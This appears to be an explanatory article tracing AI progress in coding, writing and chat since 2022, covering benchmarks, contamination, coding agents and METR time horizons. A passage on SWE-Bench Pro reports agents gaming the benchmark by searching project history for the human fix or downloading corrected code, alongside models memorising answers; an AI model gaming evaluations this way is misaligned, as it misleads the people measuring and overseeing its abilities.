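# How fast AI has improved at coding, creative writing and chat since 2022

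## What counts as evidence of progress, and where did AI stand in 2022?

A language model is a computer program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. Since 2022 people have used these programs to write software, write fiction and answer everyday questions. The programs have improved at all three, but how much depends on the kind of work and on how improvement is measured.

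A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2022) describes, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of the random draw, the same request can produce a working program on one attempt and a broken one on the next, which is why so many results in this field are reported with the number of attempts.

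Early coding tools used this ability as a kind of autocomplete. In Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced*, Alberto Chierici compares them to predictive text, since they saved keystrokes while the programmer did the engineering. A coding agent, by contrast, is a model that can read files, run programs, see the results and keep working on a software task without a person at each step.

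Researchers mostly compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The result is usually the percentage of tasks solved. Some later work instead converts results into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can be expected to finish, measured by how long the task takes a human.

### How benchmarks wear out

Suppose five leading models take a 400-question test and score between 93% and 96%. The test is saturated: it can reveal little more about which model is better, and a stronger sixth model could score only slightly higher. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap (roughly, the gap that chance alone would produce). If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which is near 1 when chance could easily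 explain the gap and near 0 when the gap is much too large for that. The index is about 0.84 for the imaginary test, but would be below 0.01 if the best model had scored 90% and the fifth 60%. Five models that all score about 30% also get a high index, but the paper calls this stagnation because scores could still rise a lot.

Of the 60 widely used benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, but that count depends on how the researchers accounted for test size. They used the square root of the number of questions when calculating the standard error, so that a few enormous tests would not dominate the comparison. When they tried other choices, the ranking of benchmarks changed little, but most benchmarks moved into a different band. A saturated benchmark may mean that models have mastered the task, or only that the test was too small or too shallow to separate them, and the score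 alone is not enough to tell which.

Another problem is contamination, which means that a benchmark's tasks or answers were in the model's training data, so the score partly reflects memory. *LiveCodeBench* (2024), a benchmark built from programming problems with known release dates, reports that one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, but almost none of the September ones. The problems are unlikely to have become that much harder in four months. On problems from other sites, the scores stayed fairly smooth from month to month, so contamination can affect some parts of a benchmark more than others.

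A falling score could still mean that newer problems are harder. To test for this, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, counted how often the names of problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles, appeared on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They then tested two OpenAI models whose training data mostly ended in September 2021. After accounting for difficulty, they found that the models did better on problems that appeared more often on GitHub, but only if the problems predated the cutoff, a pattern that difficulty alone would not produce. Test material still leaks into training data. OpenAI reported in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that every frontier model it tested (the most capable models available at the time) could reproduce the original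 human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks in that benchmark of real software bugs.

### Four kinds of evidence

Benchmark scores make up most of the record. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, so a researcher can give a new model the same test that an old one took years earlier. Even without saturation or contamination, though, a score is only as reliable as the tests used to check the answers. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports false positive rates of 30% to 60% in older collections of contest problems, where programs passed every test but were still wrong. Adding more tests reduced the rate to 4% in the paper's own collection. Benchmarks also leave out some of the abilities that real work requires. The research group Epoch AI judged that a year of rising scores in 2025 reflected genuine gains in usefulness, but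 warned that a perfect score on a graduate-level science test would not mean that a model could replace a scientist.

A controlled experiment comes closer to measuring how much AI helps people in practice. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI tool, or randomly choose which tasks allow it, and then compare the results. The difference, called uplift, is how much faster or better people work with the tool. Random assignment matters because enthusiasts would otherwise choose the tool themselves, perhaps for the tasks that suit it best. The best-known example is a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Experienced open-source developers, working on code they knew well, took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. Such experiments take time to run, and each measures particular people using particular tools. Chierici cautions that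 METR's result predates the latest coding agents and may no longer apply.

There is no test to run for a poem or a piece of advice. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) noted in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that a computer can check a program by running it, whereas prose usually needs rules of thumb or human judges. When they trained a model to write English descriptions of code, they had to grade 1,640 of them by hand.

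The usual method is a blind preference test, in which a person reads two texts without knowing who or what wrote them and picks the better one. This choice is called a pairwise preference. Public comparison sites collect many such votes from users and compute an arena rating for each model. One weakness of these tests is that people prefer texts for many different reasons. In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) attributed the chatbot's wordiness partly to the people who ranked answers during its training, because they preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Results also depend on who is judging. Mirowski and colleagues cite research in which paid online raters read stories less carefully than expert teachers did, and for their own study they hired 15 theatre and film professionals instead. Preferences are also relative, so a story can be better than its rival and still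 be dull.

Another kind of evidence comes from practitioners, people who use the tools in their own work. In *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant*, Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues (2022) gave 13 published writers eight weeks with a text editor built on Google's LaMDA model, asked them to keep journals and interviewed each of them twice. The study found things that a scored test would probably have missed. For example, the software kept trying to put a character named Sarah into every writer's story because the hidden examples that steered the model contained that name. But 13 writers can't represent writers in general, and practitioners can misjudge their own experience, as METR's developers did when they estimated their own speed. Reports from companies need even more caution. Chierici cites Anthropic's statement that its model wrote more than 80% of the code merged into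 the company's production systems in a recent month, and adds that firms making such statements have a vested interest in them.

### The starting point: 2021 and 2022

Later models have overtaken every system described here, but these systems are the baseline for measuring progress since then.

For code, the natural baseline is Codex, a model OpenAI described in July 2021 (and not its later coding agent of the same name). Chen and colleagues started with GPT-3 models, OpenAI's general language models of the time, and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. They also wrote HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. Each problem gives a function's name and a description in English, and the model has to write the code. A solution counts as correct if it passes the problem's automatic tests, which average 7.7 per problem. The researchers wrote the problems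 by hand because GitHub, and so the training data, already contained solutions to problems from many other sources.

The largest Codex model's success rate varied widely between problems. For example, it succeeded on about 90% of attempts when asked to add one to every number in a list, and on 17% when asked to add up the odd numbers in even positions. It succeeded only about once in 200 attempts when given code that scrambled letters in a simple way and asked to reverse the scrambling.

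Overall, it solved 28.8% of HumanEval at the first attempt, where GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts per problem the figure rose to 70.2%. The measure behind these numbers, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, the researchers generated n = 200 attempts at each problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over all the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

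Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the 200 are all wrong. A problem with 10 correct attempts out of 200 has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@100 above 99.9%. Because the same model can score so differently on the same problem, it is worth checking which k each score uses before comparing them.

The 100-attempt figure also depends on having tests to pick out the correct answer, and a programmer who wants the next few lines of code seldom has them ready. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters, using a version of Codex with extra training on complete functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, 77.5% when the researchers used tests to choose among 100 attempts, and 44.5% when they instead chose the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability per token.

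HumanEval's problems were easy by human standards, too. Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory computer science course to solve more of them than Codex did. Each extra step in a chain of simple operations, such as making a text lower-case and then deleting every third character, cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two to three. On a separate benchmark that mostly asked for whole programs, Codex solved about 4% of the introductory problems on the first attempt and 0.02% of the competition-level ones.

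A production version of Codex powered Copilot, which GitHub (2022) released to all individual developers on 21 June 2022 for $10 a month, after a preview with more than 1.2 million users. Copilot worked inside the programmer's editor and suggested anything from the next line to a complete function. According to GitHub, it was writing nearly 40% of the code in popular languages like Python in files where it was switched on. ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness* reported less favorable GitHub figures, with Copilot writing an average of more than 27% of the code across languages and developers accepting 26% of its suggestions. Copilot did not test the code it suggested. It could also miss a useful function elsewhere in the same file, because it read so little of the surrounding code.

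AlphaCode, which DeepMind presented in February 2022, was a research system for much harder problems, the kind set in programming contests. Contestants get a story-like description and have to work out a method, then write a whole program that runs fast enough. AlphaCode generated many candidate programs for each problem, up to a million in some tests, and discarded the roughly 99% that failed the worked examples in the problem statement. It then grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted at most ten.

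Li and colleagues entered AlphaCode in simulations of ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average it ranked in the top 54.3%, a little below the middle of the field, though its results ranged from the top 21% in one contest to the top 74% in another. The average also depends on an estimate of how quickly AlphaCode would have submitted its answers, and under the least favourable assumption it falls to the top 77%. Still, a rank near the middle is respectable, because the people in the comparison had all chosen to enter programming contests.

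ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. OpenAI built it from a model in its GPT-3.5 series. Trainers wrote sample conversations and ranked alternative answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train the model to give answers that people liked. To show the effect of this training, the launch post included a question about Christopher Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015. An earlier OpenAI model answered as if this had happened and described how excited he was. ChatGPT replied that Columbus had died in 1506, but offered to describe an imaginary visit.

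OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave wrong answers that sounded right, could fail a question and then answer it after a slight rewording, and tended to guess what an unclear request meant instead of asking. In one of OpenAI's own sample conversations, a user asks for help with a faulty program, and ChatGPT wrongly suggests that a channel is never closed, although the user's code contains an instruction to close it. At launch, the chatbot also declined questions on current topics, citing its lack of internet access, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. The launch post contained sample conversations but no benchmark scores, so the baseline for chat is much vaguer than the one for code.

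Fiction from the models of 2022 was bland and prone to cliché. Several of the writers in the study by Ippolito and colleagues compared the models' default voice to a novice's fan fiction. Mirowski and colleagues reported that leading models could typically take in only about 1,500 words at once, so in a longer story the model lost access to the beginning before it reached the end.

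## What could coding tools do in each year from 2022 to 2026?

In 2022 Copilot could write a programmer's next line of code, or sometimes a short function. By 2026 programmers were giving agents jobs that would take a person days, and some ran teams of agents at once. Most of the numbers for the years in between come from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks that measured progress well for a while but later stopped being a good measure.

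The first improvement was the chat window. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, people could describe a short script in ordinary English, such as one that renames photographs by date, and get a complete program back. If the program failed, they could paste the error message into the chat and ask for a correction. GPT-4 was only moderately good at repairs. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 fixed 47% of the Python functions in HumanEvalFix, a benchmark of short functions that each contain a bug. Between attempts, the person also had to run the code, read the error, and decide which other parts of the project to show the model.

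That last job wasn't feasible for a large project. In 2023, researchers tested a version of GPT-4 that could take in about 33,000 tokens at once, while the software projects in the test averaged 438,000 lines of code.

### A benchmark made from real bug reports

That test was SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). In HumanEval, models had written self-contained functions a few lines long. SWE-bench drew its tasks from ordinary work on GitHub, where users report a bug or ask for a feature by opening an "issue". Someone with a fix then submits a "pull request", a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve.

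The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's automated tests. For each one, they added the new tests to the project as it stood before the fix and recorded which failed, then applied the human fix and ran the tests again. They kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing and nothing crashed.

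A model gets the text of the issue and the old code, but not the tests, and has to produce an edit. The edit counts as a solution if the failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before (a median of 51 per task) still do. This is a weaker standard than a maintainer's approval, since maintainers sometimes reject code that passes every test, but a computer can apply it thousands of times. The human fixes were mostly small, averaging 33 lines in one or two files. The hard part was often finding the right lines, because the average project had about 3,000 files.

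The best model in October 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31%. Whole projects didn't fit into the models, so a search program chose which files to show them by matching words in the issue. In almost half of the tasks, with room for 27,000 tokens of code, it missed every file that the human had edited. But bad searching explains only part of the failure, because Claude 2 still solved only 4.8% when it was given exactly the right files. Extra code also seemed to get in the way, since Claude 2 did better with 13,000 tokens of retrieved code than with 50,000. More than half of its edits couldn't be applied because they didn't match the existing code closely enough.

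### How a coding agent works

In that experiment each model had to write its fix in one attempt without running any code, which few human programmers could do. A coding agent can explore the code and test its changes. SWE-agent, which Yang and colleagues built at Princeton in 2024, is a good example because they published so much about how it works.

At each step the model writes a short note about what to do next, followed by one command. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. One command searches the project for a word, another opens a file and shows up to 100 lines, and another replaces a range of lines. The agent can also run programs, so it might write a few lines that reproduce the bug, run them, find the function named in the error message, change it and run everything again. If the error is still there, it tries again. In this study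 it could continue until it submitted a fix or had used $4 worth of computing on the task.

Small details of the tools mattered a lot. SWE-agent automatically rejects an edit that contains a syntax error and shows the model what was wrong. It also shortens all but the last five results to a single line each, so that old output doesn't fill the model's context window. On a subset of 300 tasks, the full system solved 18.0%. It solved 10.3% without the special editing command, and 12.7% when it showed whole files instead of 100 lines. A search tool that showed matches one at a time, modelled on those in human programmers' editors, was worse than no search tool, because the model tended to go through every match until it ran out of money or context.

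The best evidence that the agent loop helped comes from comparing results for the same model. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of SWE-bench in a single attempt and 12.47% as an agent. Changing the model made less difference at the time, since Claude 3 Opus solved 3.79% without an agent. On the 300-task subset, GPT-4 Turbo went from 2.67% to 11.00% with a plain command line and to 18.00% with SWE-agent's own tools, so over half of the gain came from letting the model run commands and see the results. The successful agent runs cost roughly 13 times as much as single attempts.

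Still, the model had to be good enough to use the loop. Yang and colleagues tried several others, including Meta's Llama 3, and got poor results, and many models couldn't take in enough text for more than a few rounds. The start-up Cognition, which introduced its agent Devin in March 2024, had bet on agents that run for hours, but the models weren't ready for that in the company's first year, according to *Working at the frontier*, an Anthropic customer story.

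Devin was the first agent to get a widely noticed score. It solved 79 of 570 randomly chosen tasks (13.86%), with a limit of 45 minutes each, according to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024). With a sample that size, the score is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, so Devin and SWE-agent were roughly level. Most of Devin's successes took more than ten minutes. In one, the issue suggested a faulty line of code, which Devin copied in and then corrected after running the tests and getting an error.

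In another task in 2024, Devin had to make the same change to every dataset loader in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. It changed several of the files correctly but missed two, so it failed. Programmers could give an agent an edit across several files that year, but they had to check that it had found every file that needed changing.

Cognition also tried showing Devin the hidden tests, and its success rate rose to 23% on a sample of 100 tasks, partly because it could use the tests to tell when it had gone wrong. But one of the newly solved tasks had been impossible without the tests, because they required the exact wording of an error message that wasn't in the issue. Tests that require details missing from the issue later became a much more important problem.

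### 2025: a bounded task for an agent

In 2025 the loop moved from research systems into everyday tools. Anthropic launched Claude Code, an agent that works in the command line, in February. OpenAI had an agent called Codex, and the code editor Cursor could run agents on models from several companies. A programmer could now ask one of these agents to fix a bug or add a feature, let it work through the project and run the tests, then review the result.

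This went better as the year went on. Corwin (2026), in *From one Claude Code session to a team of agents*, recalls giving an early version of Claude Code a single prompt for a program in which robots make fun of someone playing video games. Claude Code needed a lot of guidance. Corwin tried the same thing in Cursor after GPT-5 came out, and the program worked the first time. A few weeks after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, noticed that he had stopped using a conventional code editor and uninstalled it. Cherny works for Anthropic and isn't a typical user, but his remark, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, helps date the change.

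Scores also rose, mostly on a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. Some of the original tasks had vague descriptions or tests that rejected good solutions. In 2024 OpenAI had experienced software engineers examine 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers reviewing each, and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. By December 2025 GPT-5.2 had reached 80% on it, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. In mid-2026 the testing company vals.ai measured 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions. Scores therefore rose from about 2% on the original benchmark to 95% on the Verified version in less than three years, though the two sets of tasks aren't quite the same.

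### Faulty tests and remembered answers

In February 2026, OpenAI said it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark.

OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In about a third of the 138, the tests insisted on details that the description left open. For example, one set of tests imported a function called *get_annotation*, which the task never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In nearly a fifth, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. For example, one set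 of tests covered all three issues that a human fix had dealt with, but the task described only the last.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI picked because its model struggled with them. It comes to 82 faulty tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. That makes Fable 5's later score of 95% look odd. If vals.ai used all 500 tasks, Fable 5 failed only 25, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass fairly. A strong model might sometimes guess the name that a test requires, but a model that had seen the original fix would already know it.

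OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was evidence that models had been trained on the fixes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered nearly impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter named *edit_only* that the task description didn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to Django adding such a parameter around version 4.1.

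To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for details they remembered, over 15 turns per task. GPT-5 was given the answers, so another model checked that it wasn't revealing too much. Gemini 3 Flash produced parts of one task's description and fix, including line numbers, from the task's ID alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from the fix for another task.

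Contamination probably had less effect on the early scores. Jimenez and colleagues compared scores on issues from before and after 2023 and found little difference for most models, although GPT-4 did worse on the newer issues. A model that solves only 2% of a benchmark also can't have gained much from memorising it. The early gains therefore look more trustworthy than the last 15 points or so.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its short life

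OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 software projects, according to Morph, which sells coding tools. The 731 public tasks cover four programming languages, while Verified covered only Python. Others are harder for models to memorise because they are in a commercial set from private code or in a held-out set.

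GPT-5.2 scored 55.6% on SWE-Bench Pro in December 2025, compared with 80% on SWE-Bench Verified. The Decoder reported that by mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 80.3% on Pro, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6%. OpenAI later calculated that the best score on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. So models were still improving quickly while Verified scores seemed to show a slowdown.

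It is harder to say how much of that rise came from the models, because a score also depends on the software that runs the loop. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran the same models in different set-ups. GPT-5.4 mini solved 38.3% of the tasks with a plain command line and 50.7% in OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI itself reported 54.4%. According to Morph, developers' own results are 15 to 30 points higher than those from Scale's standard set-up. However, CAIS got a higher score for Claude Opus 4.6 than Anthropic had reported.

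Agents could also cheat by looking up the human fix. A software project normally comes with a complete history of its changes, which contains the fix if it runs past the date of the bug report. CAIS published examples of agents that searched the history for the answer or tried to download the corrected code. It then hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that more capable models might find other ways to cheat. Cognition had already removed the later history when it tested Devin in 2024.

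Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied fixes in this way. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that this had a large effect on the rankings. GPT-5.5 in Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro in that index, about half the figure in the comparison with Fable 5, but between 64 and 84 on the index's other tests. Its overall score rose from 65 to 76 after Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another benchmark, DeepSWE.

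Then OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be. Many of the faults were familiar, such as a task that asked for a single space when the hidden test required two. Other tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete fixes. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

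Fable 5 scored 80.3%, which is higher than the share of tasks that either count found to be sound (73% or 66%), so it must have passed some of the broken ones. This doesn't prove memorising or cheating, because some tests were too easy to pass. But a five-point gap between two leading models on this benchmark doesn't mean much.

### Newer tests

OpenAI didn't name a replacement this time. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, leaves out the SWE-bench family and includes several newer tests. The gap between models depends on the test. On DeepSWE v1.1, GPT-6 Astra scores 74.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 73.8%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at the command line, GPT-6 Astra scores 57.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 19.1%.

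The highest recent scores come from Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic reports that the model scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra, 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 32.4% for Fable 5.1. On FrontierSWE v2 it scored 69.9%, and GPT-6 Astra was second with 65.5%. The comparison doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released later in November. Fable 5.1's score dropped from 50.9% on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1 to 32.4% on version 2.0 because the test changed.

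AI developers ran or chose most of these tests themselves. An outside evaluation, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), put Fable 5.1 first in its coding index on 3 September, with 70 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 67, about level with Fable 5, but cost less than half as much per task. Some of the progress in 2026 was in doing the same work for less money.

### 2026: days of work, and teams of agents

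Most benchmark tasks are much shorter than the longest jobs that people gave agents in 2026. In January, Cursor's chief executive said that GPT-5.2-Codex had worked for a week without interruption and built a web browser from scratch, with more than three million lines of code. Neowin's *OpenAI's most advanced coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, is now available via API* (2026) lists the parts it wrote, including the text layout software. The number of lines is a poor guide to how well the browser works.

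The payments company Stripe used Claude Fable 5 for a more ordinary job, a migration across a codebase of 50 million lines. The model finished in a day, while Stripe estimated that a team would need more than two months by hand. These figures come from Anthropic's launch material, as relayed by CodingFleet, a seller of coding tools. The time saved depends on Stripe's estimate. Migrations like this suit an agent well because they repeat the same sort of edit, though Devin missed two files on this kind of work in 2024.

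A model can only take in so much text at once, and after hours of work the record of what it has done no longer fits. Models have usually dealt with this by summarising their work so far and continuing from the summary, but each summary can lose something useful, such as why an earlier fix failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI let Codex keep notes throughout a job and search the older text.

Coding tools can also do longer jobs by dividing them up. Claude Code gained agent teams on 5 February 2026 with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. These let it run several agents on parts of the same project, each with its own working memory. The Context's *Claude Opus 4.6 makes multi-agent work feel practical, but not automatic* (2026) judged that cost and coordination were still obstacles, and both remained so for some time. In August, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026)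 reported that agents cooperated well when one could treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but had trouble working as equals over a long period. By November, Anthropic was reporting that in its tests Fable 5.2 could direct more than a thousand other agents.

Individuals also ran teams of agents. In late 2025, Corwin was spending an hour a night trying to get one feature of a video game working. A year later, agents running around the clock on several computers completed about eight pull requests a day, and Corwin spent the hour playing the game to see if it was fun.

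The table sums up the progression. Its percentages come from different tests, so only those with the same test name are comparable.

| Date | Tool | Typical job | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GitHub Copilot | A line or a short function | HumanEval: 28.8% (the 2021 Codex model) |
| 2023 | GPT-4 or Claude 2 in a chat window | A short script | SWE-bench: 1.31% (GPT-4 Turbo), 1.96% (Claude 2) |
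| March to May 2024 | Devin; SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo | An edit across several files | SWE-bench: 13.86%; 12.47% |
| 2025 | Claude Code, Codex, Cursor | A bounded task, with tests | SWE-bench Verified: 80%; SWE-Bench Pro: 55.6% (both GPT-5.2, December) |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | A day or more of work | SWE-bench Verified: 95.0%; SWE-Bench Pro: 80.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Days of work, often by a team of agents | FrontierCode 2.0: 49.1%; FrontierSWE v2: 69.9% |

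### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The most striking team project of 2026 was a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written as software. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and mathematicians had since been working towards a version that a computer could check. To produce one, they had to rewrite the argument in a language such as Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. The rewrite had to include steps that a human reader would skip, and people expected it to take years.

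Anthropic announced in September that its agents had done it in 11 days. Dozens of agents, running an internal model about as capable as Fable 5.1, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, was in charge. The mathematical guidance was occasional short instructions about what to do next, such as to finish a particular theorem soon.

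The first attempts made some early progress, but failed when the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Peng and others at Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) solved this with Prove2Me, a platform that maps all the theorem statements and how they depend on each other, so any agent can see what still needs proving and pick something that nobody else has done. It also describes each theorem in plain English, so that agents can find and reuse earlier results. The project worked with the same kind of model once the agents were better organised, much as better tools had raised GPT-4 Turbo's score in 2024.

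The agents wrote about six billion tokens. At Fable 5.1's public price of $50 per million, that would cost around $300,000, not counting the tokens they read.

As evidence about coding, the result avoids most of SWE-bench's problems. Lean checks the whole proof, whereas hidden tests check only some of a program's behaviour, and a separate program confirmed that the agents had proved the right statement. But this checking also made the task unusually well suited to agents, because they could find out at every step whether they were right. They also had a human proof to follow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London with a five-year grant to do the same job, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He was still impressed by the formalisation, and told Anthropic that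 the agents' work was now robust enough for others to build on.

Two months later, a team of 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2 reproduced the proof without the special platform, using general tools and a shared database (Martin, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model took 30 hours.

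## How long a software task can a model finish, and how fast is that growing?

Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare, so METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2023, the first GPT-4 could do software tasks that take a person about three and a half minutes, and in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take more than five hours. METR calls these lengths time horizons. They have grown exponentially, but estimates of the doubling time range from about three to seven months, depending on which models and tasks are included.

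### Timing people and testing models

METR published the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which started with 170 tasks. The shortest 66 were single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script (a file of commands) out of four file names. Another 97 took from a minute to 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research problems counted as eight hours each. One nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. Another task, which took just under an hour, was to work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, then write a program to do it.

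The researchers then timed professionals with an average of about five years' experience as they tried the tasks, collecting more than 800 attempts that totalled 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. On the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. The researchers estimated the time for 21 tasks that had no usable human attempts.

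Each model attempted each task about eight times, working as an agent with tools. A program scored every attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's results:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Fitting the curve means finding the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Because of the logarithms, going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from one hour to two.

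The same curve gives the task length for any other success rate p:

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86, using natural logarithms. Its 80% horizon is then 12 minutes, and it has a 20% chance of finishing a five-hour task. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A programmer who needs an agent to succeed four times out of five should therefore expect it to handle only tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon.

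The imaginary model's 99% horizon would be 17 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human, though many people take it to mean that the model can work for two hours before it needs help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organisation posts new estimates, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes. A model with a short horizon can also run for a long time, because it can keep running without making progress. The week that GPT-5.2-Codex spent building a web browser is therefore not a measurement of its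 horizon.

Large jobs don't always count as long tasks. METR gives the example of 1,000 maths problems that take an hour each. It treats this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each take one problem. A real multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals another problem and the next step depends on what has already been tried. Stripe's repetitive code migration probably falls somewhere in between.

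A model's chance of success varies between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore help with some failures but not most.

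The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour horizon means two hours of work for a newcomer. In a small experiment with METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix issues than the people who maintained the code, and that the models' success rates were in line with the contractors' times. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes, so an agent's horizon may seem disappointingly short to someone who knows the project well.

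### Seven months per doubling

Kwa and colleagues tested 12 frontier models released since 2019 and plotted each model's horizon against its release date. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons at an 80% success rate doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate made little difference to the growth rate.

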